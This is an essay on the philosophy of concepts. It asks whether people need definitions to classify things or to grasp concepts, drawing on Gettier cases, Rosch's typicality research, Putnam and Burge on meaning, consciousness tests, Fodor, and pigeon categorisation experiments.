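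Chisholm was a particularist, and he objected that methodists choose their criterion arbitrarily. A philosopher who starts from the claim that all knowledge comes from the senses has not yet accepted any cases of knowledge that could support it, and applying it may force him to reject things he plainly knows. Chisholm conceded that particularists beg the question against the sceptic, but he thought nobody could deal with the problem without doing so.

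Methodists also face a regress, because to apply a condition one has to recognise that something meets it. Suppose a zoologist defines a mammal as an animal whose females feed their young on milk. To apply this to an unfamiliar animal, she has to recognise that the fluid it produces is milk. If the priority of definition holds for every concept, she cannot know this until she has a definition of milk. If she defines milk as "a white fluid containing fat and protein", she then has to define "white", "fluid", "fat" and "protein". If she defines it as what female mammals produce for their young, she has to know whether the animal is a mammal before she can tell whether the fluid is milk.

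Suppose that knowing x to be F requires knowing that x meets condition G, that knowing this requires a definition of G in terms of H, and so on. The chain can go on forever, return to an earlier term, or end with a condition that someone can recognise without a definition. In the first two cases, nobody can use the definitions to classify anything, and in the third, the principle that the definition must be known first has an exception.

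A defender can restrict the principle to certain concepts. Wolfsdorf reads Socrates this way, as content to know that this is water and that is wine, and as asking for definitions mainly in ethics. Prior's example of ordinary knowledge is someone who knows that it is raining because she is looking at the rain through a window. The regress could stop at observations like hers if the definitions of ethical terms eventually led to things people can observe. In Plato they seem not to. Wolfsdorf argues that to know that justice is a virtue, Socrates needs to know what virtue is as well as what justice is, and the series appears to end with knowledge of the good, which people cannot observe.

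Immanuel Kant described a similar regress for rules. If people always needed a rule to decide whether a case falls under a rule, they would need a further rule to apply that one. He concluded that judgement is a talent that can be practised but not taught.

Definitions are still useful when their conditions are easier to check than the concept is to recognise. Few people can tell at a glance whether 221 is prime, but it is easy to check that 13 × 17 = 221, which shows that 221 is not prime.

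### Gettier's counterexamples

Counterexamples famously refuted one definition of knowledge. Under that definition, a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. Edmund Gettier gave two counterexamples in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), a paper of about three pages, where he also suggested that Plato had perhaps accepted a definition of this kind in the *Meno*.

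In one of them, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, although he is aware of neither fact. The argument against the definition is short:

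1. Smith has a justified true belief that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.
2. Smith does not know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.
3. Justified true belief is therefore not sufficient for knowledge.

Gettier supports the first premise by assuming that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that she is also justified in believing whatever she correctly deduces from a justified belief. For the second premise he offers little more than the remark that Smith's belief is true because of the coins in Smith's own pocket, which Smith has not counted. Most philosophers accepted the second premise anyway and gave up the definition without having a better one. If the priority of definition applied to knowledge, none of them could have known that Smith lacked knowledge, and the definition they had been using implied that he had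 it.

It is harder to say what entitled them to this judgement. They probably did not have the right principle beforehand, because philosophers had to compare cases to work out which kind of luck matters. They may have been applying an unstated principle, such as that a belief which is true by luck is not knowledge, but that one is too broad, since a detective who happens to overhear a confession is lucky and still knows who did it.

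Perhaps it was enough that they were competent speakers. People who have used the word "know" for years, and been corrected by others, probably apply it well to most clearly described cases. Their judgements would then be fallible evidence that others can check. Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported in 2001 that American students of East Asian and South Asian background were more willing than other students to credit someone in a Gettier case with knowledge. This difference did not appear in several later studies. Edouard Machery and colleagues (2017) found that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States judged some justified true beliefs not to be knowledge.

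Agreement of this kind is good evidence about how people use the word. It is weaker evidence about the nature of knowledge if everyone could be wrong about that nature, as everyone once was about the nature of water. Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, raises a related difficulty for philosophers who hold that conceptual analysis must come before scientific investigation. They cannot use observation to decide whether an analysis is adequate, so they have to explain what else decides it.

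Brian Weatherson argued in 2003 that we might have to give up the judgement about Smith. If justified true belief is a simple, systematic account of knowledge that gets nearly everything right, it could be worth keeping even if it gives a few surprising verdicts. Few philosophers have followed him, but the proposal is not absurd, and people do sometimes revise a judgement about a case to save a good theory.

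### Correcting cases and principles together

Nelson Goodman made such revision part of a general method in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He argued that a rule of logic is justified if it agrees with the inferences people accept, and that an inference is justified if it agrees with the rules. People amend a rule if it allows an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circle was virtuous. John Rawls applied the method to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the state in which principles and judgements fit together "reflective equilibrium". He gave weight only to considered judgements, which exclude those people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain.

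In Gettier's example, a judgement about a case defeated a principle, but a principle can also defeat judgements about cases. In *Republic* I, Socrates argues that it is never just to harm anyone, although most Greeks, according to Wolfsdorf, would have counted harming one's enemies as just. He rejects ordinary examples that hardly anyone disputed, so agreement about a case does not guarantee that people are right about it.

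Principles and judgements can also fit together and all be wrong. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett (1980) used the gambler's fallacy to make this point against Goodman. A gambler may expect black after a long run of red and sincerely endorse the rule that black is then more likely. His rule and his inferences agree, but both are wrong. The same worry arises when everyone in a Platonic dialogue accepts Socrates' assumptions about courage or self-control. Correcting principles and judgements against each other works only if enough of the starting judgements are sound, and it helps to have an independent way to check them. The apple sorter can cut a few apples open, and the gambler can count the results at the roulette table, but it is not obvious how Euthyphro could check his judgements about piety.

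### Disputed and novel cases

If people can recognise clear instances of a concept without defining it, the trust claim is too strong. A weaker version, that people need the defining conditions to settle disputed or novel cases, is more plausible. This is close to the view that Vlastos and Beversluis attribute to Socrates.

Vasilis Politis gives another reason for needing a definition, as Long explains in a review of Politis's 2015 book, *The Structure of Enquiry in Plato's Early Dialogues*. A pupil asked what a river is can answer by pointing to one. But strong arguments on both sides of some other question, such as whether virtue can be taught, may make it doubtful whether the supposed examples of virtue are examples at all. Pointing to them then doesn't help, and the enquirer needs a general definition.

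Long doubts that the dialogues follow this pattern. Socrates and Meno would disagree about whether a woman who rules a city justly is an example of virtue, because Meno thinks ruling is a man's virtue. Their disagreement has nothing to do with whether virtue can be taught. This counts against Politis's interpretation of Plato, but not against the weaker trust claim, since it only adds another way for examples to be disputed.

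Even the weaker claim needs a qualification, which Socrates himself suggests. He tells Euthyphro that people who disagree about which of two numbers is larger do the arithmetic, and people who disagree about weights use a balance. They become enemies over right and wrong, where they have no such procedure. Wolfsdorf thinks Socrates wanted definitions to fill this gap. But merchants settled disputes with a balance long before Newton distinguished weight from mass. To settle a disputed case, people need more than the examples they already agree on, but what they need may be a measurement instead of a definition.

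A definition that fits all the clear cases may also fail to settle the disputed one. "Prosecute wrongdoers, whoever they are" and "prosecute wrongdoers outside your own family" give the same verdict on every stranger but different verdicts on Euthyphro's father. Euthyphro and his relatives therefore cannot choose between the two rules using only the cases they already agree on.

Philosophers faced the same difficulty after Gettier. In an example that Alvin Goldman published in 1976, Henry looks at a real barn without knowing that the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look just like barns from the road. Philosophers disagree about whether he knows that he is looking at a barn. Suppose one definition of knowledge requires a justified true belief that does not rest on a falsehood, while another requires a justified true belief and the ability to tell the true situation from likely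 alternatives in which the belief would be false. Under both definitions, Smith does not know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, but Henry knows that he is looking at a barn only under the first.

Using one of these definitions to decide about Henry requires a further reason to prefer it. The definition might, for instance, better explain why people value knowledge, or fit better with what psychologists learn about perception. If no such reason is found, people can still stipulate an answer where they need one. A law that sets the age of majority at eighteen settles the case of a seventeen-year-old in this way, though nineteen would have fit the ordinary meaning of "adult" just as well.

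## Concepts without known defining conditions

A legislature can define "adult" by setting an age, but nobody has set defining conditions for most everyday words. People can tell furniture from vehicles and games from chores, yet few could state a condition that covers all furniture or all games and nothing else. If the trust claim is true, people should not trust most of the classifications they make.

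The grasp claim is easier to accept because it leaves open what a person needs besides correct sorting. Knowledge of the defining conditions is an obvious candidate, but requiring it would mean that hardly anyone grasps "furniture", since few people know what its defining conditions are.

### The classical view

For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists assumed that people mentally represent the defining conditions of their concepts. Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, reconstruct this assumption from the work of philosophers, linguists and psychologists. On the classical view, a person represents a concept by one summary description of the whole class. For example, a person has a single description that fits every bird, rather than separate ones for robins, chickens and the family canary.

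The features in the description are each necessary and together sufficient. For a square, they might be that it is a closed figure, has four sides, and has equal sides and equal angles. The features must also be essential to the concept, so even if no bachelor wore a wedding band, not wearing one would not be part of the description. Descriptions also nest, so the description of a square contains the whole description of a quadrilateral and adds to it.

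This rules out concepts that apply for either of two unrelated reasons. A baseball pitch, for example, is a strike if the batter swings and misses, or if he lets it pass and the umpire calls it a strike. Smith and Medin suspect such concepts are rare and mostly artificial, but admit that nobody has firm evidence about how common they are.

They also distinguish a concept's core from its identification procedure. The core determines what falls under the concept and how it relates to other concepts, while the identification procedure is what people use to recognise instances. Someone may pick out the grandmothers at a wedding by their grey hair, but a woman is a grandmother because she has a grandchild. The classical view is mainly about the core, so showing that people recognise things by features that are not necessary doesn't refute it.

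### Games and furniture

Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of games in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) is the best-known case against defining conditions. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, describe it as a series of plausible definitions, each followed by a counterexample. Games need not involve competition, because the card game patience does not, or winning and losing, because a child can play by throwing a ball against a wall and catching it. Being amusing is not enough to make something a game, because whistling can be amusing and is not a game. Wittgenstein concluded that games are related like members of a family, some of whom share a nose or a way of walking, though no single trait is common to all of them.

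Jerry Fodor had similar trouble defining the verb "paint". Covering something with paint is not enough, because an exploding paint factory may cover the bystanders without painting them. Requiring an agent does not help, because a man who kicks over a bucket of paint and covers his shoes has not painted them. Requiring the agent to cover the surface intentionally also fails, because Michelangelo did that to the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, but he painted a picture on the ceiling rather than painting the ceiling. If covering the surface must be the agent's main aim, the definition still implies that Michelangelo painted the tip of his brush each time he dipped it. Laurence and Margolis think Fodor may be unfair here, because "he painted his brush" could be odd to say without being false.

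Smith and Medin read Wittgenstein's argument as a claim about the progress of research so far. Decades of work have failed to produce defining features for many concepts, and the sceptic concludes that there are none. A single good definition of "game" would refute that conclusion for games, and philosophers may have been looking for visible features instead of abstract ones. This is a fair defence of the classical view, but it does little to support the trust claim. Even if a definition of "game" exists, nobody has found it, and people have had no trouble recognising chess and football as games without it.

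Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, made Wittgenstein's suggestion measurable. They chose twenty members of each of six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. The furniture items ran from "chair" down to "telephone". Each of 400 students received six names, one from each category, and had a minute and a half per name to list the thing's attributes. Two judges then deleted attributes that were plainly false. They also credited an attribute listed for one member to any other member of which it was plainly true, but they could not add attributes of their own.

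In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all twenty members, and in the other two none did. Three of those four attributes also applied to many things outside the category. People eat all fruit, for instance, but they also eat bread.

Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute by the number of category members that had it, and scored each member by adding up its attributes' weights. Suppose a category has four members, with the attributes AB, BC, CD and DE. No attribute belongs to all four. B, C and D each belong to two members, and A and E to one, so BC and CD score 4 while AB and DE score 3. Other people had already rated how well each real item fitted their idea of its category. Ranking the items by score closely matched ranking them by these ratings, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean the same order.

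The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had two. For fruit, the figures were 16 and none. Rosch and Mervis thought this might explain why people who heard about the experiment still felt sure that all members of a category must have a lot in common. On their account, people who hear "fruit" think of apples and oranges, which do have a lot in common.

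The students' lists show which attributes come to mind in ninety seconds, and people leave out what seems too obvious to mention. Laurence and Margolis note, for example, that nobody writes that a bird is an object. Smith and Medin similarly point out that people asked for features may list the ones they recognise things by rather than the concept's core, which for clothing might be as abstract as "intended to be worn by a human". The experiment therefore leaves open whether furniture has defining conditions, but it shows that people can agree closely about which things are good examples of a category even when the attributes they can readily name do not define it.

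### Disagreement about borderline members

People do not agree about every case. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave 30 students 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the first belonged to the second. The students answered again in a separate session, and another 24 students rated how typical each item was. The students agreed with each other and gave consistent answers on clear members, such as a chair for furniture, and on unrelated items, such as a cucumber. They disagreed on items in between, such as bookends, and many changed their answers the second time. According to figures from the psychologist Gregory Murphy, quoted in the essay *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, the students changed their minds on 22 per cent of the intermediate items and under 3 per cent of the clear ones.

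If the students had checked each item against the same complete list of precise conditions, they should have given the same answers both times. A defender of the classical view can say that their lists were incomplete. Smith and Medin add that some words have two definitions, so that a tomato is a fruit to a botanist because it has seeds and a vegetable to a cook because of its place in a meal. A definition can also be vague, as long as it is exactly as vague as the concept it defines. Laurence and Margolis give the example of "black cat". Something is a black cat if and only if it is black and a cat, and a very dark grey cat is a borderline case of both the concept and its definition.

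These replies are possible, but a simpler explanation fits most of the data, namely that people accept whatever resembles the category closely enough. Hampton reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's results in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that the chance of people accepting an item depended strongly on how typical it was. He also found systematic exceptions, and traced some of them to unfamiliar items or to associations that affected the typicality ratings but were irrelevant to membership.

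People sort clear cases of furniture consistently and unclear ones inconsistently, although nobody has supplied a definition of the concept. Staff at a furniture shop will reliably send chairs to the right floor, but they may disagree about bookends, and the shop may have to make a rule. It is hard to see how nearly all competent speakers could be wrong that chairs are furniture, although consistency does not always show that people are right.

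### Odd numbers

Typicality also led many psychologists to conclude that concepts like fruit have no defining conditions. People rate some fruits as better examples than others. In ratings from 1973 that Laurence and Margolis reproduce, where 1 is best and 7 worst, an apple scored 1.3, a fig 4.7 and an olive 6.2. People are also quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit than that a pomegranate is. They argued that if fruits were simply the things that meet certain conditions, all fruits would meet them equally, and it would be strange for some to be better fruits than others.

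Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested this reasoning on concepts that seem to have exact definitions. They repeated the rating experiment with four everyday categories (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and four apparently well-defined ones (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure). People gave graded ratings for all eight. In both kinds of category, they were also quicker to confirm the membership of typical members than of less typical ones. In a last experiment, Armstrong and colleagues first asked new participants whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. The participants judged categories such as "odd number" to be well defined, but then still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

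People rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though a whole number is odd if and only if dividing it by 2 leaves a remainder of 1. Graded ratings for fruit therefore do not show that "fruit" lacks an exact definition. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a concept may have both a core and a separate procedure for identifying its members. If so, ratings and response times may reflect how easily people recognise a thing, and its membership may depend on the core alone.

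This doesn't show that "fruit" has a definition or undermine the evidence about borderline cases. Some of McCloskey and Glucksberg's students changed their answers about whether bookends are furniture from one session to the next. People may find 3 a better odd number than 447, but they don't change their answers about whether 447 is odd, and nobody thinks 12 is odd because it is close to 11 and 13. Armstrong and colleagues argued that lists of features are too crude to describe mental categories in general, but they did not conclude that the classical view was right.

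*Concepts Don't Work That Way* argues that philosophers who look for definitions are looking for something that is not in people's heads. One reader replied that he had drawn and recognised circles for years before he learned that a circle is the set of points in a plane at the same distance from a centre. The definition fits the circles he had been drawing, even if he never used it to recognise them. So a concept may have defining conditions that the people who use it do not know.

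### Elms, water and arthritis

The idea that a concept has unknown defining conditions is more plausible for some concepts than for others. Malt suggests that unclear cases among artefacts seem to arise because the categories have no clear boundaries, as when someone wonders whether a television is furniture or an electrical appliance. Concepts of natural kinds, such as trees and metals, seem to have something more like a core, although people often do not know the necessary and sufficient features.

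Kripke and Putnam used such cases in the 1970s to argue that a person can have a concept while being ignorant of, or wrong about, the things it applies to. Laurence and Margolis discuss the example of smallpox, which people once thought was caused by evil spirits, divine punishment or bad blood. If those beliefs had been part of their concept's definition, they would have been thinking of some other ailment, and modern doctors could not say they were wrong about smallpox. The symptoms they went by were also a poor guide, because a case of smallpox might not produce them and another disease might.

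Putnam admitted in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He knew only that both were deciduous trees, so whatever was in his head was the same for both words. Yet when he said "elm" he meant elms, and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. Putnam explained this by a "division of linguistic labour". Some members of a community can tell elms from beeches, or gold from brass, and the others use the words with the same extension because they are willing to defer to those experts. Speakers still need some knowledge of their own, and Putnam thought that English speakers must be able to tell tigers from leopards, but need not be able to tell elms from beeches.

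If Putnam has the concept of an elm even though he cannot sort elms correctly, then correct sorting isn't necessary for having a concept, and grasp can't be correct sorting with something added. This is consistent with the grasp claim, which denies only that sorting is enough. One could also say that he has the concept but understands it poorly, as many people would probably say about their own grasp of "elm". The case doesn't refute the trust claim, as long as the person who knows the conditions can be someone else. Putnam can trust a botanist's list of the elms in a park, and the botanist may know what defines an elm.

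In 1750 nobody knew the defining condition for water, because no chemist yet knew what it was made of. Putnam argued that the word already applied to H₂O and to nothing else. He imagined a distant planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. A traveller who brought some home in 1750 could have passed it off as water, and everyone who accepted it would have been mistaken. People in 1750 therefore identified water correctly in the cases they met, but would have made mistakes over a wider range. Because there was no XYZ around, they could trust that the liquid in the well was water without knowing the formula, although the strict form of the trust claim implies that they should not have.

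Tyler Burge extended the argument beyond natural kinds in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). He described a patient who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that it makes joints stiff and painful. The patient tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he accepts this and asks what else could be wrong with his thigh.

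Burge holds that the patient believed, falsely, that he had arthritis in his thigh, and so already had the concept of arthritis. He then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, growing up in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments that includes the one in his thigh. There the man would be right, and his word would express a different concept because the people around him use it differently.

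The patient gets one of the defining conditions wrong and so misclassifies a case. If Burge is right, a person can have a concept without fully knowing its conditions or classifying every case correctly. Some critics say instead that the patient has his own concept, which covers such pains in both joints and limbs, and is mistaken only about what the word "arthritis" means. That would explain why he expected the doctor to treat his thigh, but it explains less well why he accepts the doctor's correction at once. If he had been using his own wider concept all along, his belief about his thigh was true, and the doctor has only taught him what a word means. The critics' view also has the awkward consequence that he and the doctor were never talking about the same thing when they discussed his "arthritis".

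### Implicit knowledge of conditions

The best defence of defining conditions is that people may know them without being able to state them. David Chalmers and Frank Jackson argued for a view of this kind in "Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation" (2001), replying to critics who pointed out that hardly any concept has an explicit analysis. They held that someone who has a concept can work out what it applies to in a scenario, given a full enough description and enough careful thought. Philosophers who heard Gettier's cases did this when they judged that Smith lacked knowledge. The pattern of such judgements over all scenarios gives an intension in the functional sense. A definition would at best summarise this pattern, and a person can have the intension without one.

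Chalmers and Jackson's account works well for games. Few people can define "game", but most could decide from a description whether an unfamiliar pastime was one. Bookends are harder, because the implicit condition doesn't settle whether the concept applies to them if people keep changing their answers however much they are told. Chalmers and Jackson can accept that, just as Carnap accepted that Karl's word *Mensch* has a vague boundary.

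Their account also explains how chemists could discover what water is without changing what "water" meant. Suppose someone in 1750 had read a complete description of the world, including the fact that the clear, drinkable liquid in rivers and lakes was nearly all H₂O. She could have worked out that water was H₂O. If she had read that the liquid was XYZ instead, she could have worked out that water was XYZ. She would already have had an implicit condition for being water, something like "the stuff that makes up the liquid we drink and wash in", and the chemical formula would follow from that condition and the facts.

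A full description of the trees' leaves and bark would not let Putnam pick out the elms, because he does not know which leaves are elm leaves. The description would also have to include what botanists call the trees. His implicit condition is therefore roughly "the kind of tree that experts call 'elm'". Chalmers has defended this treatment of words that people use by deferring to others. When Burge's patient considers only the pain in his thigh, he calls it arthritis, but he withdraws the claim once he learns how doctors use the word. His condition, too, must include some deference to doctors.

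It is odd to say that someone knows the defining conditions of an elm if he knows only that elms are whatever the experts call "elm". The condition picks out the right trees, but he learns nothing from it about what they are like. It also cannot be everyone's condition, because if botanists too meant only "whatever the experts call 'elm'", the word would not pick out any kind of tree. Deferring to experts works only if some people can recognise elms in another way, though they might do it from good specimens and long practice, without a definition.

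Using the reply to support the trust claim also weakens that claim, because if every competent speaker knows the conditions implicitly, the claim no longer rules out trusting ordinary sorting. An implicit condition also offers no independent check on a doubtful verdict. Suppose a doctor wonders whether a colleague has classified an unusual rash correctly. Hearing that he knows the conditions implicitly doesn't help her if the only evidence for this is how he classifies rashes, whereas she could check a stated condition against the rash herself. The colleague's verdict may also depend on his beliefs about skin disease, and not only on what he means by the word, which is the difficulty Quine raised for Carnap.

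The grasp claim faces a further difficulty. If knowing the conditions implicitly just means being able to classify every fully described case, then grasp is only correct sorting over the widest possible range. Someone who thinks grasp involves more would have to say that it also depends on how people reach their verdicts, as when one pupil finds the triangles by counting corners and another by counting sides.

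### Testing for consciousness

Researchers have no agreed definition for deciding which patients and animals are conscious, in the sense of having experiences such as pain, though the answer matters a great deal. Implicit knowledge does not seem to settle the disputed cases. A biologist could know everything about the nerves and behaviour of an octopus and still wonder whether it feels anything. Chalmers and Jackson include facts about experience in their full descriptions of a scenario, because it is disputed whether anyone could work those facts out from the physical ones. A reader of such a description would learn whether the octopus is conscious, but only because the description already contained the answer.

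Consciousness researchers start from cases that nearly everyone accepts as conscious or unconscious. One test, the perturbational complexity index, measures how the brain responds to a magnetic pulse. Electrodes on the scalp record the response, and a program compresses the recording. A response that spreads widely and varies from place to place is hard to compress and gets a high score. Silvia Casarotto and colleagues (2016) calibrated the test on 150 people who could say what they had experienced, either at the time or afterwards. The conscious conditions included being awake and dreaming, and the unconscious ones included sleep and anaesthesia after which people reported no experience. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error.

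They then tested patients who could not report anything. Of 38 patients diagnosed as minimally conscious, 36 scored above the cutoff. So did nine of 43 patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, meaning awake but not conscious. For those nine, the test result conflicts with the diagnosis, and their families would want to know which to believe.

In "Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds" (2020), Tim Bayne and Nicholas Shea defend a reason for sometimes believing the test. They propose treating consciousness as a natural kind, like gold or water. Researchers begin with people who clearly show ordinary signs of consciousness, such as speech and deliberate action, and look for other properties of the brain or behaviour that come and go with those signs. If many such properties keep occurring together, a common underlying cause may be the best explanation. Researchers can then look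 for the other properties in a patient who cannot speak, and may even decide that the ordinary signs are misleading in some cases. People did much the same with gold. They began with heavy, yellow lumps, found tests that depended on the metal's internal structure, and concluded that some of the yellow lumps were not gold.

On this account, the assumption of a common cause, rather than a definition, justifies the extension. That assumption could be false, as it was for jade, which looked like one kind of stone but proved to be two minerals. Properties that accompany consciousness in healthy adults might likewise separate into several clusters in infants or animals, and researchers would then have to decide which clusters, if any, to call consciousness.

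Critics also object that the calibration depends on reports. If someone had an experience and forgot it before waking, Casarotto and colleagues would have counted that person as unconscious, and the error would have affected the cutoff. Matthias Michel has defended consciousness research against the charge that its methods cannot be calibrated. The early history of the thermometer suggests why this charge may be too strong. People first judged thermometers by whether they matched sensations of hot and cold, and later used them to correct those sensations, before physicists had a satisfactory theory of temperature. They could do this partly because different thermometers gave consistent readings. Tests of consciousness would gain support in the same way if independent tests gave the same results for the same patients.

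The more serious objection is that a test that works on humans may not work on other kinds of beings. Researchers who start from humans agreed to be conscious are like the learner who sees one tiger and has to guess what the word means. Everyone in their sample has a human brain, a mammalian cortex and a living body, as well as whatever organisation of information goes with being conscious. Any of these might be what matters, and researchers cannot fully settle which by comparing conscious people with unconscious ones, because both groups have cortices and living bodies. Ned Block raised a version of this objection in 2002 using Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*, who behaves much as people do but has a very different physical make-up. Block argued that we have no idea what would count as a good reason for deciding whether Data is conscious.

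Bayne and colleagues (2024), in "Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond", acknowledge that most existing tests are of limited use and that researchers have none for many of the groups that need them most. Their uncertain cases include newborn babies, brain-injured patients, animals, laboratory-grown brain tissue and AI systems. The argument from a common cause is stronger when the new case resembles the agreed ones. The nine patients in Casarotto's study have damaged human brains, and the calibration included people with brain injuries who could still communicate, so the nine patients' doctors have good reason to take the scores seriously and to look for other signs of awareness. An octopus has no cortex, so before adapting the test to it, researchers need some reason to think that the complexity of the response matters and the cortex does not.

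## Sorting correctly and grasping a concept

The program that calculates the perturbational complexity index can tell conscious people from unconscious ones very accurately, yet nobody thinks it has the concept of consciousness. This fits the grasp claim but supports it only weakly, because people may simply be unwilling to credit such a small program with any concept at all. A better argument starts from concepts that apply to the same things:

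1. Someone who grasps the concept of a creature with a kidney grasps that concept in particular, and not merely another concept that applies to the same creatures.
2. If all and only creatures with hearts have kidneys, a person who grasps only the concept of a creature with a heart can still sort the creatures with kidneys from the rest perfectly.
3. Perfect sorting is therefore not enough for grasping the concept of a creature with a kidney.

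People credit each other with concepts partly to explain what they think and do. If a colleague tells the vet who listens for heartbeats that a dog's kidneys are failing, she has no idea what to expect. Someone could still say that she has both concepts, but crediting her with the concept of a kidney would explain nothing about her that the concept of a heart doesn't already explain.

We could also require her to sort possible animals correctly. She would fail, because she would accept an animal with a heart and no kidney. This test distinguishes having a heart from having a kidney, but it doesn't work for every pair of concepts.

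### Fodor's case against sorting

In *Having Concepts* (2004), Jerry Fodor attacked what he took to be the standard view in twentieth-century philosophy, that having a concept consists in being able to sort things under it, draw certain inferences with it, or both. Suppose all dogs bark and nothing else does. A person who has the concept of a barker but not of a dog can then sort the dogs correctly. Which concept she is using depends partly on how she would sort a silent dog or a barking seal.

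Such questions can't distinguish two concepts that necessarily apply to the same things, as "triangular" and "trilateral" do. Another of Fodor's examples is the number two, which is also the only even prime. A young child can pick out the bowls with two apples without having heard of primes, and she would sort every possible bowl the same way whether she used "two" or "as many as the only even prime". Fodor concludes that her sorting shows she has the concept "two" only if she sorts by that concept. But then she must already have it, so having it can't consist in being able to sort.

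He also asks which dogs a person must be able to sort to have the concept of a dog. Nobody can sort the dogs that died long ago and left no trace, so if the concept required sorting every dog, nobody would have it. A weaker requirement would be to recognise good examples in good conditions, but skills of that kind don't combine as concepts do. Blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight and night-fliers at night, and neither skill is much help with a night-flying bluebird, which a birdwatcher might know only by its song. Yet anyone who can think about bluebirds and about flying at night can think about night-flying bluebirds.

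Fodor himself holds that to have the concept of a dog is to be able to think about dogs as such. If dogs are Granny's favourite animals, a person who thinks of them only as Granny's favourites isn't using the concept of a dog. This view is plausible but leaves open what thinking of dogs "as such" involves. Fodor's wider theory ties the content of a mental symbol to whatever the symbol reliably varies with, and *Fodor's ingratitude and change of heart?* (2004) objects that this theory faces the same difficulties he raises for sorting. For instance, a symbol that varies with triangular figures also varies with trilateral ones. In *Putting Concepts to Work*, Prinz and Clark object that Fodor separates thinking from action. They argue that his theory allows for a creature that has concepts but never acts on them, whereas real brains are there to guide action.

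The example of the child with the apples suggests another reply to Fodor. The child and a mathematician agree about every bowl, but only the mathematician can explain why 4 and 6 are not prime. So they differ in an ability other than sorting. If that is right, Fodor has shown that sorting correctly is not enough to grasp a concept, which is all the claim about grasp requires, but he has not ruled out that some other set of abilities is enough.

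### Pigeons that sort photographs

Experimenters can sometimes test what an animal would do with the equivalent of a barking seal. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported an experiment with five pigeons and more than 1,200 colour slides. They showed about 80 slides in a session, roughly half of them with at least one person in view, and occasionally gave a bird grain for pecking while a person was on the screen. The people in the slides varied in number, age and clothing. The birds learned quickly, and Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) stress that the birds could also sort slides they had never seen before.

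The new pictures matter because pigeons have remarkable memories for images and might have memorised the original slides. But success with new pictures doesn't show that the birds were looking for people. A new slide may share a colour or texture with an old one, and a bird that responds to the resemblance will often be right. Herbranson et al. (2017) note that when an animal succeeds with photographs, it isn't always clear what it has learned.

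Later experimenters tried to find out by altering the pictures. They trained four pigeons on 80 photographs, half of which showed people. They rewarded two birds for pecking at the pictures with people and two for pecking at those without. They scored the birds on a scale where 1 means perfect discrimination and 0.5 means none. The two pairs scored 0.93 and 0.88 on the training pictures, and 0.73 and 0.75 on new ones.

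The experimenters then cut the photographs into eight-by-eight-pixel squares and shuffled them. The inner part of a face took up about 560 pixels on average, so no 64-pixel square could contain one. Three of the four birds could still sort the pictures they had trained on, but only one could sort new pictures shuffled in the same way. The birds apparently sorted the familiar pictures by recognising patches of colour and brightness they had seen before.

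In a final test, the experimenters pasted people onto backgrounds that the birds knew from pictures without people, so that the person called for one response and the background for the other. Both affected the birds' responses, but the person had more influence only for the two birds that had earned grain by pecking at pictures of people. All four birds had sorted the original photographs well, but they had not all learned to do it in the same way.

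Pigeons also do badly on some concepts that are easy to define. After 49 sessions, they had not learned to sort 80 drawings by whether a dot lay inside or outside a closed curve. When experimenters coloured the inside red and then gradually darkened it to match the outside, the birds learned to sort new drawings, but only to a limited extent. Since pigeons had trouble with "inside" but little with "person", they are probably relying on how pictures look. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) likewise think that pigeons typically reduce a complicated picture category to a few visual features.

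### Monet and Picasso

Watanabe, Sakamoto and Wakita (1995), in *Pigeons' discrimination of paintings by Monet and Picasso*, trained eight pigeons to tell ten paintings by Monet from ten by Picasso. The birds then sorted paintings by both artists that they had never seen. They also treated Cézanne and Renoir like Monet, and Braque and Matisse like Picasso, so they can't have been relying only on memory of particular paintings or on a habit peculiar to one painter.

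Turning the Monets upside down disrupted the birds' sorting, but turning the Picassos upside down did not. Watanabe and colleagues suggested that the birds had been responding to the objects in Monet's paintings, which are easier to make out than those in cubist ones. A test case like this can point to the condition a sorter uses, although it can't show whether a pigeon sees a painted tree as a tree.

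Watanabe later taught pigeons, in only 22 sessions on average, to peck at children's paintings that people had judged good and to ignore ones they had judged bad. These birds could also have succeeded by memorising most of the pictures while paying little attention to the categories, as Scientific American's *The Pigeon as Art Critic* explains. Watanabe tested for this with new paintings, and the birds sorted those too.

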